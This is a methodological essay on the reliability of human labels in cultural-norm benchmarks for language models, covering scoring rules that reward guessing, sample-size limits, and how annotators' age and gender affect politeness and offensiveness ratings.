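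Wong and Paritosh argue that when labels are averages of several ratings, reporting only the agreement between individuals understates the labels' reliability. AraBehave, for example, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.58, which appears to describe single annotators because it is close to the weighted kappa for pairs. The benchmark's labels are averages of three ratings, and the formula for averaged ratings gives them a reliability of 0.81. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, since the lower one shows how much individuals disagree.

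The formula works only if the added annotators are like the existing ones. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) explains this condition for exams, where the questions must be equivalent or drawn at random from a large pool. Annotators for a country are rarely a random sample of its population. If researchers recruit 30 graduates in their twenties through a paid panel, their average label may be a very reliable guide to what such graduates think and still be wrong about everyone else. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) similarly treats the formula's result for a panel of five AI models as an upper bound, because models from different companies may differ in ways that don't average out.

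The formula also applies only to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, which Bazaid and Zubiaga used. In MuDAS, the majority label stayed the same for 95.8% of the repeated comments, slightly more often than individual labels did. But the same three people labeled the comments both times, so this doesn't show how three other Egyptians or Moroccans would have labeled them.

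### The accepted range in Culturally-Aware Conversations

Havaldar and colleagues' accepted range, the average plus or minus 0.674 standard deviations, assumes a normal distribution. Three choices among five replies do not resemble one, so the rule can give odd results.

Suppose three annotators choose replies 1, 3 and 5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the range extends 1.35 on either side of the average, from 1.65 to 4.35. After rounding, replies 2, 3 and 4 count as correct, although nobody chose 2 or 4. The answers from the two annotators who chose 1 and 5 count as wrong.

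If three annotators choose replies 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2.33, the standard deviation is 2.31, and the range runs from 0.78 to 3.89. Replies 1 to 4 all count as correct, including three that nobody chose, and reply 5 counts as wrong even though one annotator chose it.

| Annotators' choices | Range before rounding | Replies that count as correct | Annotators whose own choice is wrong | Score of a random guess |
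|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 to 2.00 | 2 | 0 | 20% |
| 2, 2, 3 | 1.94 to 2.72 | 2, 3 | 0 | 40% |
| 1, 3, 3 | 1.56 to 3.11 | 2, 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 to 2.67 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 60% |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.65 to 4.35 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 60% |
| 1, 1, 5 | 0.78 to 3.89 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 80% |

In a divided country, the rule will often accept a reply that nobody there prefers. If 70% of office workers prefer the third reply in the slide-deck question and 30% prefer the first, then with three workers chosen at random, the rule will accept the second reply 63% of the time and the first only 22% of the time. Recruiting more people would make this worse, because with a large panel the rule would almost always accept the second reply and reject the first.

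### How disagreement raises the scores

The last column of the table shows that a language model can score better just because annotators disagree. Each additional reply in the accepted range raises a random guess's chance of being right by 20 percentage points. A guess has a one in five chance when all three annotators agree, and a four in five chance when they choose 1, 1 and 5.

If all the annotators chose at random, the labels would contain no information about any culture. A model that also guessed at random would still score about 55%. A model that always picked the middle reply would score 82%, because ranges built from scattered choices usually include the middle. The five real models averaged between 49% (for India) and 64% (for America). These scores are hard to judge because Havaldar and colleagues report no score for guessing or for always picking the middle reply.

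This also complicates their conclusion that models adapt best to Western norms. Random guessing would produce the same 15-point gap between America and India if three quarters of the American items had one more acceptable reply than the Indian items. The models' lower score on the Indian items could therefore mean that the Indian annotators agreed more closely, which would make their labels more reliable.

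Researchers can correct for this as kappa does, by subtracting the score expected from guessing and dividing by the largest possible gain over guessing. Suppose the American items accepted three replies on average and the Indian items two, so that guessing would score 60% and 40%. The corrected scores would be 0.10 for America and 0.15 for India, which would reverse the order of the two countries. The actual average numbers of accepted replies are easy to calculate from the annotators' choices.

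It would also help to know how well people do on the same test. Researchers could build each range from two annotators and check whether the third annotator's choice falls inside it, then repeat this for every annotator. If people from India matched each other's ranges only half the time, a model that scored 49% would do about as well as they do.

### What 48 conversations can show

A score based on 48 conversations is imprecise even if the labels are perfect. When a model's true accuracy is around 50% or 60%, its score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. For example, GPT-4.1 got 34 of the 48 American conversations right, or 71%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 82%. That interval nearly includes 56%, the lowest American score of any model.

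A difference between two countries' scores includes the uncertainty of both. If the scores are independent, the difference has to be about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap between America and India ranged from 6 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 25 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the only model whose gap exceeded 20.

All five models did better on America, but this is much weaker evidence than five separate tests would be, because Havaldar and colleagues gave the models the same conversations and marked them against the same ranges. If the three Indian annotators misread an item, all five models could lose the point.

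None of these intervals account for the choice of annotators. Three other people from India would have produced different ranges, and the models' scores would have changed even if the models gave the same answers. Havaldar and colleagues could estimate this effect by leaving out one annotator at a time and scoring the models again. Quadrupling the conversations to 192 would halve the margin of error due to the number of items, but the labels for a whole country would still depend on three people.

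## How labels differ with the annotator's age and gender

Annotators' age and gender may affect which replies they choose. For example, three women in their twenties may have different ideas from three retired men about how a boss should talk. Most researchers who have tested for such differences used ratings of offensive language, and only a few used judgements of style.

### Politeness ratings in the United States

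The closest evidence on style comes from POPQUORN, an American dataset introduced in Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). For one of its tasks, they recruited 506 people through Prolific, a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Each participant read about 50 work emails, imagined that a colleague had sent them, and rated each one's politeness from 1 to 5. The emails included 1,372 from the energy company Enron and 2,346 versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Krippendorff's alpha for the 25,042 ratings was 0.43, about the same as in Lee and colleagues' study of hate speech.

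Pei and Jurgens compared groups with a regression, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding the others constant. Women rated the same emails 0.04 points lower than men did, and every older group rated them higher than people aged 18 to 25 did. When 262 other Americans rated how offensive Reddit comments were, again from 1 to 5, men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly, and the age pattern was quite different.

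| Age | Politeness rating compared with ages 18–25 | Offensiveness rating compared with ages 18–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | +0.29 | −0.19 |
| 30–34 | +0.08 | −0.17 |
| 35–39 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| 40–44 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| 45–49 | +0.30 | −0.09 |
| 50–54 | +0.31 | −0.14 |
| 55–59 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| 60–64 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Over 65 | +0.21 | +0.12 |

Rewriting the emails to be more polite raised their average politeness rating from 2.8 to 3.6, a gain of 0.8 points. The gap between men and women was about a twentieth of that gain, and the gaps between the youngest group and the others ranged from a tenth to almost two fifths of it. Education also made a larger difference than gender, with college graduates rating the emails about 0.15 points lower than people who had only finished high school.

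The politeness ratings do not rise steadily with age. People aged 25 to 29 rated the emails 0.21 points higher than people aged 30 to 34, a gap as large as the one between the over-65s and the youngest group. It seems unlikely that a norm would change at 25, mostly change back at 30 and change again at 45. The ten age groups averaged only about 50 people each, so a few generous raters in some of them could explain much of the variation.

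### Fifty ratings from one person

Pei and Jurgens report very small p-values for most of the politeness gaps, but these are probably too small, because their model allowed for some emails being more polite than others and not for some annotators giving higher ratings than others. If an annotator finds nearly everything polite, about 50 ratings are higher as a result, and the model treats them as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that annotator's age group.

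A standard formula for grouped data gives a rough idea of the correction:

variance multiplier = 1 + (ratings per person − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the share of the leftover variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. If *r* were 0.1, the multiplier would be 5.9 and the standard errors would be 2.4 times as large. The p-value for the gap between men and women would rise from 0.002 to about 0.2, so chance could easily explain that gap. The gap between the over-65s and the youngest group would stay significant unless *r* exceeded about 0.28.

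Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings with a model that gave each annotator a separate baseline. They found no average difference by age or gender. Pei and Jurgens had found several by age, and Maurer and colleagues think the separate baselines may explain why the results differ. Their method is deliberately strict because it also includes over a hundred features of the comments and shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have removed a small but real difference. They did not reanalyse the politeness ratings, so it is unclear whether the age gaps there would remain.

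The gaps can also change a great deal when researchers use only part of the data. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, analyzed 1,000 of the offensiveness ratings and found that men gave an average of 1.77 and women 1.58. They called the difference significant, using a test that treats every rating as independent. In the full set of 13,036 ratings, Pei and Jurgens had estimated the gap at only 0.02. The men in the smaller sample may have included a few strict raters, or they may have rated more offensive comments.

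### Judgements of cultural fit in ten countries

In *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), people in ten countries judged AI-generated images of greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and festivals. Annotators had to have grown up mostly in the country they judged. They scored each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched its prompt, including details the prompt left unstated, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. These scores concern cultural expectations in general, and only a few of the images have much to do with how people talk.

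| Country | Annotators | Men | Women | Ages 18–24 | Ages 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 35 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Canada | 34 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Chile | 35 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| China | 40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Germany | 51 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| India | 32 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Iran | 28 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
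| Japan | 25 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Poland | 27 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| South Africa | 83 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Reported average | | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Women gave higher scores than men in five countries and lower scores in the other five, so the small overall gap does not reflect a general tendency. The gap is largest in Chile, where about 22% of the annotators, or roughly eight people, were women. Even if men and women did not differ in any country, testing ten countries would give a 40% chance of finding at least one gap significant at the 5% level.

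The age gap is more consistent. People aged 45 and over gave lower scores than those under 25 in seven countries, the same score in Iran, and higher scores in Canada and China. But the size of the gap, too, depends heavily on Chile, where the average annotator was 31 and probably few were over 45. If each of the ten countries counts equally, leaving Chile out cuts the gap between the youngest and oldest groups from 0.06 to 0.03.

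Nayak and colleagues compared these gaps with the gap between two random halves of the ratings, which was only 0.01. However, each half included some of every annotator's ratings, so a strict annotator would lower both averages about equally, whereas a strict woman lowers only the women's average when the ratings are split by gender. Splitting the annotators at random would have been a fairer comparison, and would have produced larger gaps by chance.

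They suggest that older people may be more critical because they are more deeply rooted in their culture. If that is right, older people's lower scores are the better labels. But older annotators might also be stricter about all AI-generated images. Researchers could test this by having the same people rate images with no cultural content, such as a bowl of apples. If the older annotators scored those lower too, their knowledge of the culture would not explain the gap.

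### Sexism labels from 45 countries

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed sexism labels for 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish. Six people labelled each tweet, and the annotators came from 45 countries. In a simple initial model that treated every label as independent, both age and gender had significant effects. For example, people aged 23 to 45 had 23% higher odds of calling a tweet sexist than people aged 18 to 22.

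They then fitted a second model that gave each tweet and each annotator a separate baseline. The difference between these age groups shrank to 3%, and neither age nor gender had a significant effect. The first model estimated that people aged 46 and over were less likely than the youngest group to call a tweet sexist, but the second estimated that they were slightly more likely. Some differences by ethnicity, education and region remained significant, so the second model could detect group differences when they were large enough.

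Mohammadi and colleagues add that the majority of men and the majority of women gave the same label to 74% of the tweets, which they take as a sign of consistency between the genders. That figure means little without comparing it to the agreement between randomly chosen groups, as Lee and colleagues did for hate speech. Gender would make a difference if random groups agreed on more of these tweets, such as 85%, but not if they also agreed on about 74%.

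The study is about offence and does not describe any one country's norms. Only 73 of the 302 people who labelled English tweets came from English-speaking countries. Pooling countries could also hide real differences. If women were stricter than men in Spain but more lenient in Mexico, the two differences could cancel out in a model that estimated one gender effect for everyone.

What looks like a difference between countries may also be a difference in age or gender. In *JuICE*, the benchmark of cultural errors in AI-written text, 90% of the Korean annotators were women and 80% were 24 or younger. In Bangladesh, 93% were men, and in the United States, 30% were 45 or older. If the Koreans marked more errors of tone than the Bangladeshis, a researcher couldn't tell whether the reason was nationality or gender. Koch and colleagues avoided this problem for gender by having two women and one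 man label the YouTube comments from each of their three countries. But they warn that they can't attribute disagreement to any demographic trait with panels this small.

### What a comment does, and whether people understand it

Men and women might agree on how polite a comment is but disagree about its purpose. In *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026), 543 people in Britain and the United States labelled comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. They could choose any of ten social meanings, such as support, conflict, romance and status (which includes praise and thanks). Social meaning is closer to communication style than offence is, but annotators judged a comment's purpose, not whether it was appropriate.

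Men chose an average of 1.83 labels per comment and women 1.70. People under 25 and Americans also chose more labels than others. Men and women differed somewhat in which labels they chose, with men more likely to see romance where women saw trust or support. This difference was statistically significant but very small. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, is about 0.05 when calculated from the published figures.

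If men and women interpreted comments by different norms, annotators should agree more with their own gender than with the other. For support on YouTube, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.26 among all annotators, 0.26 among women and 0.24 among men. For conflict on Reddit, it was 0.32 among all annotators, 0.27 among women and 0.36 among men. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that people from the same demographic group agree more, but judging by these figures, sharing a gender seems to make little difference.

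Age and gender may also affect whether annotators label an item. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive English social media comments were, and let them answer that they did not understand a comment. Women gave this answer 5% of the time and men 3%. People aged 50 and over gave it 5% of the time and younger people 4%. The researchers left these answers out of the rest of their analysis, which slightly reduced the influence of women and older people.

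These percentages may reflect people's willingness to admit confusion rather than how well they understood. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said 6% of the time that they did not understand, compared with 2% for people in sub-Saharan Africa and in a group of countries around China. Americans and Australians are unlikely to have found English comments harder to understand, so they may have been readier to admit confusion. The same could be true of women and older people. Havaldar and colleagues did not let annotators say that they were confused, so anyone unsure what a reply meant would have had to guess, and the label would not show it.

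### Higher ratings and different choices

Two groups' average ratings can differ because one group rates everything higher or because the groups prefer different replies. Suppose younger and older annotators rate each of the boss's five replies about the slide deck from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The last two columns show two ways the older annotators' average could be 0.2 points higher.

| The boss's reply | Younger annotators | Older annotators, if they rate everything higher | Older annotators, if they prefer a milder reply |
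|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 (harshest) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

If older people rate every reply higher, both groups still think the second reply is best, so the label is the same whichever group the researchers recruit. If older people prefer a milder reply, recruiting them would change the label to the first reply. The age gaps in POPQUORN are averages over thousands of emails, so we can't tell from them which is the case. Havaldar and colleagues had annotators choose one reply, so a habit of rating everything higher would not affect their labels.

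But Pei and Jurgens asked how polite an email was, not whether it was appropriate. Suppose younger and older people want the same politeness from a boss, but older people perceive every reply as slightly more polite. Older people would then find a blunter reply polite enough, and might choose it. So a uniform shift in perceived politeness could change the label, even though a uniform shift in appropriateness ratings would not.

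Some of the written comments that Nayak and colleagues collected show annotators differing only in strictness. Two Polish annotators both objected that the food in an image of a family sharing a platter of pierogi was not real pierogi, but one gave the image 0 and the other gave it 0.5.

Researchers have to check whether the gap between groups changes from item to item to find groups that really prefer different things. Maurer and colleagues did this for offensive language. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment had little effect on the youngest annotators' ratings, but the effect was larger the older the annotators were. In a separate dataset on hate speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, and liberals showed the opposite pattern. These differences cancel out in an average, so looking only for an overall age gap would miss them.

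Maurer and colleagues also analysed the D3CODE ratings and found signs that women were more offended than men by comments containing slurs related to prostitution. They randomly split the annotators into two samples and fitted the model to each. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both samples, even though all the annotators followed the same instructions and rated comments from the same set. A difference between groups on one type of comment therefore needs to be confirmed with new annotators.

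Mehrotra and colleagues cite a POPQUORN comment that called women's studies dumb. Annotators under 30 gave it the highest offensiveness rating, and most of those aged 50 and over gave it the lowest. But one person in their early fifties also gave it the highest rating, so even here age doesn't reliably predict an individual's view. It would be useful to run similar tests on POPQUORN's emails. If older and younger people rank the emails in the same order of politeness, the age gap is mostly that one group gives higher ratings overall. If they rank some emails differently, researchers could check whether those emails share features such as first names or jokes.

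### Politeness in Okazaki

Some of the longest-running evidence on age, gender and style from outside the United States comes from Okazaki, a city in central Japan. Researchers surveyed its residents in 1953, 1972 and 2008 (Yokoyama and Asahi, 2018, *Logistic Regression Analysis on 55-year Language Change of the Honorifics Use*). The linguist Kenjiro Matsuda describes the survey as a questionnaire about the use and awareness of honorifics.

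*Changes in the Politeness Level of Utterances and Social Factors* (Yanagimura, 2014) reports that in all three surveys, women were more polite than men, and people with more education were more polite than those with less. Middle-aged and older people were more polite than the young, who tended to be blunt. Politeness rose over the decades, particularly between the second and third surveys.

*What Happened to the Honorifics in a Local Japanese Dialect* reports that sex, age and education once strongly influenced how people in Okazaki used honorifics, but that their influence weakened over 55 years. Someone who relied on the 1953 survey would therefore overestimate how much Japanese men and women differ now.

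These results describe how people speak, not how they label other people's speech. A woman who uses more honorifics than her brother may agree with him about how a boss should address an employee. Or she may expect more politeness from everyone, and so rate the same email as less polite than he would. Men and women may also misreport their own speech in different directions, as Trudgill found in Norwich. To study labels directly, researchers would have to ask men and women of different ages in Okazaki to judge the same remarks.

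### Ageing and generation

If older Americans do find emails more polite than younger Americans do, it may be because people perceive more politeness as they age. Alternatively, people born in the 1950s may have learned different standards than people born around 2000 did, and kept them for life. A single survey can't separate these explanations, because everyone in it who is the same age also belongs to the same generation.

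The Okazaki surveys show that a single survey can mislead. Inoue (2015), in *Late Adoption of Honorifics*, plotted the length of people's answers against their year of birth. Each of the three surveys produced a line that sloped downwards, with long answers from older people and short ones from teenagers, and the lines lay side by side. Inoue points out that a researcher with only one of these lines would predict that answers would become shorter as the young replaced the old.

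Okazaki became more polite, although the same reasoning would have predicted a blunter city because the young were blunter in every survey. Yanagimura found that this was partly because people changed as adults. The surveys covered the generation born around 1940 three times, and its members were more polite after half a century than they had been when young. This change, which linguists call late adoption, rules out the idea that each generation keeps the style it learned in childhood.

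Even repeated surveys do not settle everything, because the whole society may be changing at the same time. Suppose that a person's politeness depends on age, year of birth and the year of the survey:

politeness = *a* × age + *b* × birth year + *c* × survey year

A person's age plus their birth year equals the survey year, to within a year. Adding any number to both *a* and *b* and subtracting it from *c* therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. The generation born around 1940 may have become more polite because its members grew older, or because everyone in Okazaki was becoming more polite. Researchers can choose between these explanations only by making a further assumption, such as that age, birth year or survey year has no effect.

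Ageing may not affect everyone in the same way either. A later project compared the Okazaki data with a new survey. According to a summary in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research projects, the project identified two patterns of change within individuals, "late adoption" and "early adoption", and found that a speaker's personal attributes were related to which one they followed.

How long a label stays useful depends partly on whether differences between age groups come from ageing or from generation. Suppose annotators in their twenties choose a blunter reply to the slide-deck item than annotators in their sixties do. If ageing is the cause, the younger group's labels will still describe people in their twenties in 2060, but not the group itself, whose members will be in their fifties and sixties. If generation is the cause, the labels will still describe that group, and bluntness will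 become more common among bosses as older generations retire. Researchers could start to distinguish the two causes by giving the same item to the original annotators ten years later and to a new group in their twenties.

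## What a record of age and gender can show, and how many annotators it takes

Recording annotators' age and gender, as Havaldar and colleagues did, is easy, but with three people per country it isn't enough to show whether men and women, or young and old people, choose different replies. Individuals differ from one another far more than groups do, so researchers need dozens or hundreds of people to detect a difference between groups.

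### Group averages and individual people

Suppose two equally large groups, one older and one younger, rate the politeness of emails. Their average ratings differ by 0.3 points, about the largest age gap that Pei and Jurgens found, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The gap accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. If one person from each group rated the same email, the person from the group with the higher average would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

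POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings depend much more on the individual annotator than on the annotator's demographic group. Maurer and colleagues fitted two versions of a regression on gender, race, age and education. The first accounted only for some comments being more offensive than others, and 14 of its 16 differences between groups were significant. The second also gave each annotator a separate baseline, and none of the differences were significant. The estimates barely changed, but they became less certain. People aged 25 to 29 rated comments 0.30 points lower than the over-65s in both versions, but the standard error of that gap rose from 0.04 to 0.16. With only 262 annotators, the second version can't establish whether age has an effect.

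The standard error of the gap between men and women rose from 0.020 to 0.072. With about 50 ratings per person, this increase implies, by the formula for grouped data, that lasting differences between individuals account for about 24% of the variation not explained by the comments or demographic traits. By a similar rough calculation, gender accounts for about 0.01% of the variation among ratings of the same comment. Age accounts for 2% to 3%, but part of that is chance, because the ten age groups averaged only 26 people each.

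Other characteristics of annotators may be more informative than age and gender. In their main analysis of POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues tested 455 possible effects, and only seven held up. Five were features of the comments, such as the number of negative words. The other two combined a trait of the annotator with a feature of the comment. For example, men and women reacted differently to comments that named people, such as Trump. In the D3CODE ratings, annotators' concern for protecting others from harm predicted their ratings whatever the comment was like, in both halves of the sample. For labels of style, asking annotators how much they value harmony at work may be more useful than asking their age.

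### Predicting one person's labels

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual is like from the average of a group. In 2023, Matthias Orlikowski and others used it to explain why demographic traits did not help a model predict annotators' labels when the model already had each annotator's identity as input. They did not test combinations of traits, so a more detailed profile might still have helped.

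In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested such profiles on 147,648 labels from 2,614 American annotators across five tasks, including POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the label a particular person would give a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number for that annotator, or both.

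The researchers first tested the models on new texts labeled by annotators from the training data. The demographic profile improved predictions a little, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the profile to the ID number made no substantial difference. They then tested the models on annotators who were not in the training data. An ID number could not help with these annotators, because the models had seen none of their labels. The profile should have helped if the models had learned how, say, older women with degrees tend to rate, but the gain was negligible.

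Orlikowski and colleagues found that the profile had helped with familiar annotators mostly when nobody else shared their combination of traits. Such a profile identified the individual, as an ID number would. The profile made little difference for people who shared theirs with many others.

The researchers suggest that there may be little for a model to learn, citing Hu and Collier's finding that annotators' characteristics alone explained less than 10% of the variation in labels in several datasets.

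### Why some studies find that demographics help

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model contains several small networks, called experts, and uses the annotator's traits to help choose which experts predict a rating. On a dataset of toxic comments, it had a lower error than all five comparison models for every demographic group. It also did well on offensiveness, but on politeness it only tied with the best comparison model for gender and education.

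These results conflict with Orlikowski and colleagues' less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues' model also learns about each annotator, and 91% of the politeness annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so it could do well by recognising individual annotators. The toxicity result is better evidence that traits matter, because the overlap there was only 40%. The toxicity dataset also has 17,172 annotators and about 213 ratings for each combination of traits, compared with about 85 for politeness in POPQUORN, which gives a model more chance to learn what members of a group have in common. But the competing models differed in design as well as in how they used demographics, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the traits.

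Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and others in which adding annotators' traits improved predictions, while adding their ID numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. They leave the reason to future work, but suggest looking at the datasets and the design of the models.

The subject of the text matters as well. Annotators' race had a clear effect in a study of offensiveness whose researchers deliberately chose posts about race. By the same reasoning, an annotator's age may matter more for an item about how to address a grandparent than for one about a slide deck.

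### How many people a comparison needs

Researchers can calculate in advance how many people they need in each of two groups:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / gap²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists (80% power). With a standard deviation of 1, detecting a gap of 0.3 points requires about 175 people per group, and detecting a gap of 0.04 points, like the one between men's and women's politeness ratings in POPQUORN, requires almost 10,000. A standard deviation of 1 is slightly cautious, since ratings of the same POPQUORN email had an average standard deviation of 0.89, according to Xu and colleagues.

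These numbers apply when each person gives one rating. Having each person rate 50 emails adds less information than having 50 times as many people, because one person's ratings are not independent of each other. If lasting differences between people account for 24% of the variation, as in the offensiveness data, 50 ratings from one person give about as much information as single ratings from four people, and a thousand ratings from that person would give hardly more.

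| Gap between groups | People per group, one rating each | People per group, 50 ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 400 |
| 0.04 | 9,800 | 2,500 |

By this calculation, POPQUORN's 506 politeness annotators were enough to detect a gap of about 0.13 points between men and women, three times the gap that Pei and Jurgens reported.

The last column applies only to a gap averaged over many items. On a single item, such as the slide-deck item, each person gives only one useful rating, so researchers need about 350 people to detect a gap of 0.3 points between men and women. To detect a 0.3-point difference in that gap between Japan and the Netherlands, they would need about 350 men and 350 women in each country, or 1,400 people in all.

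### Three people and lopsided panels

Suppose one country's panel consists of a woman and two men, and the woman usually chooses a milder reply than the men. This may reflect a preference common among women in that country, or only her own. Her age or work experience could also explain it, if she is the only one of the three who is under 30 or has never worked in an office. The data can't separate these explanations, because the panel has no second woman to show how much women differ from one another.

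Combining countries helps only a little. If each of Havaldar and colleagues' eight panels had two people of one gender and one of the other, researchers could compare men and women within each country and average the eight differences. Assuming the same variation as in the table, the true average gap would have to be about 0.6 points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result also wouldn't show how large the gap is in any particular country.

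Many panels of three can't be used to compare men and women because all three annotators have the same gender. If researchers draw three people at random from a population that is half women, this happens a quarter of the time. With one panel in each of eight countries, the chance that it happens in at least one is 90%.

Recruitment can produce much more lopsided panels than random draws would. The Bangladeshi panel in *JuICE* had 13 men and one woman. Drawing 14 people at random from a population with equal numbers of men and women would produce a panel at least that uneven only about twice in a thousand draws. All six VideoNorms annotators were in their late twenties, so that dataset can't show whether older people would have labelled the clips differently.

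Even in a large dataset, one group may happen to label more items of a certain kind than other groups do. In the social media comments that Maurer and colleagues analysed, those with a lot of slang and misspellings had more Hindu annotators than other comments did, and those annotators tended to rate them as not hateful. The analysis therefore showed Hindus reacting differently to unusual spelling, which Maurer and colleagues attributed to how the data had been sampled. Having everyone label the same items, or assigning items at random within each group, makes such coincidences less likely.

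### Quotas and reweighting

If researchers know that a panel is unbalanced, they can give more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose 100 annotators from one country choose among the boss's five replies, numbered from 1 (mildest) to 5 (harshest). The 80 annotators under 40 choose 3.0 on average, and the 20 older ones choose 2.4. The two age groups are equally large in the population the researchers want to describe.

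| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel | 80% | 20% | 2.88 |
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% | 2.70 |
| Weight per person | 0.625 | 2.5 | |

Each weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Reweighting moves the average from 2.88 to 2.70 but makes it less precise, because the result now depends heavily on 20 people. If choices vary equally within both groups, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 64 people.

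The researchers could have avoided this loss with a quota, which sets in advance how many people to recruit from each group. With 50 people from each age group, the simple average would have been 2.70 if the groups had chosen as before.

A quota can differ from the makeup of the population. For a dataset on how doctors talk to patients, Xu and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and other Americans, which makes the groups easier to compare. A researcher who wanted the national average would have to reweight, since Asian Americans make up far less than a quarter of the population.

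Reweighting can't help if a group is missing altogether. However researchers weight the choices of six people in their late twenties, they can't learn what a 60-year-old would choose. Reweighting is also unreliable when a group has only one or two members. Only one of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators was a woman, so to make her represent half the population, researchers would have to count her choices 13 times as heavily as each man's. Her opinion would then make up half the label, and the result would be less precise than one from four equally weighted annotators.

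Neither quotas nor weights ensure that recruits are typical of their group. Xu and colleagues warn that people on Prolific tend to be younger, more educated and more comfortable with technology than the general population. A 65-year-old who regularly takes online surveys may count toward the quota but talk differently from most 65-year-olds in the country.

If two groups choose almost the same replies, reweighting also makes little difference. Changing the shares from 80/20 to 50/50 moves the overall average by three tenths of the gap between the groups' averages. A gap of 0.3 points moves it by 0.09 and a gap of 0.04 by about 0.01, far too little to change which of five replies counts as correct. Researchers who can add only a few annotators may therefore gain more by recruiting people who know the situation, such as office workers for the slide-deck item, than by balancing the numbers of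 men and women.

### What records are good for, and what they cost

Recording age and gender is still worthwhile on a small panel, because it shows readers whose choices the labels represent. Readers who know how young the Korean annotators in *JuICE* were will be cautious about relying on their labels for conversations between grandparents.

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined the papers behind 30 popular tests of language models, 29 of which had used human annotators. Seventeen of the 29 reported no demographic information about the annotators, and none of the 29 reported age, gender or ethnicity. Most of these tests cover facts, school subjects or common sense, where an annotator's age probably matters less than for manners. But a few, such as one on social situations, are close to tests of norms.

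Later researchers can also use these records to combine datasets. Orlikowski and colleagues could assemble their five-task collection only because the original researchers had recorded every annotator's age, gender, race and education and linked them to that person's labels. With three annotators per study, 30 studies would be needed to reach 45 men and 45 women, enough to detect a gap of 0.3 if each person rated about 50 items. The studies would also need comparable items and instructions.

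Datasets are easier to combine if they use the same categories. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reused Orlikowski and colleagues' collection but left out the safety ratings, partly because that dataset grouped people by generation instead of by age bracket. It also left out the sentiment ratings, whose annotators were all over 50.

The details that make records useful can also identify people. POPQUORN's 506 politeness annotators have 293 different combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education. At least 80 of them must have a combination that nobody else in the study shares, because two people for every combination would take 586 annotators. Someone who knew that a woman of a certain age and occupation had taken part might pick out all her ratings.

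Annotators on a panel of three are even easier to identify. If a dataset lists one Korean woman in her twenties who volunteered at the researchers' university, her colleagues may recognise her. Her views on sexist jokes or religious customs might be sensitive, unlike her views on slide decks.

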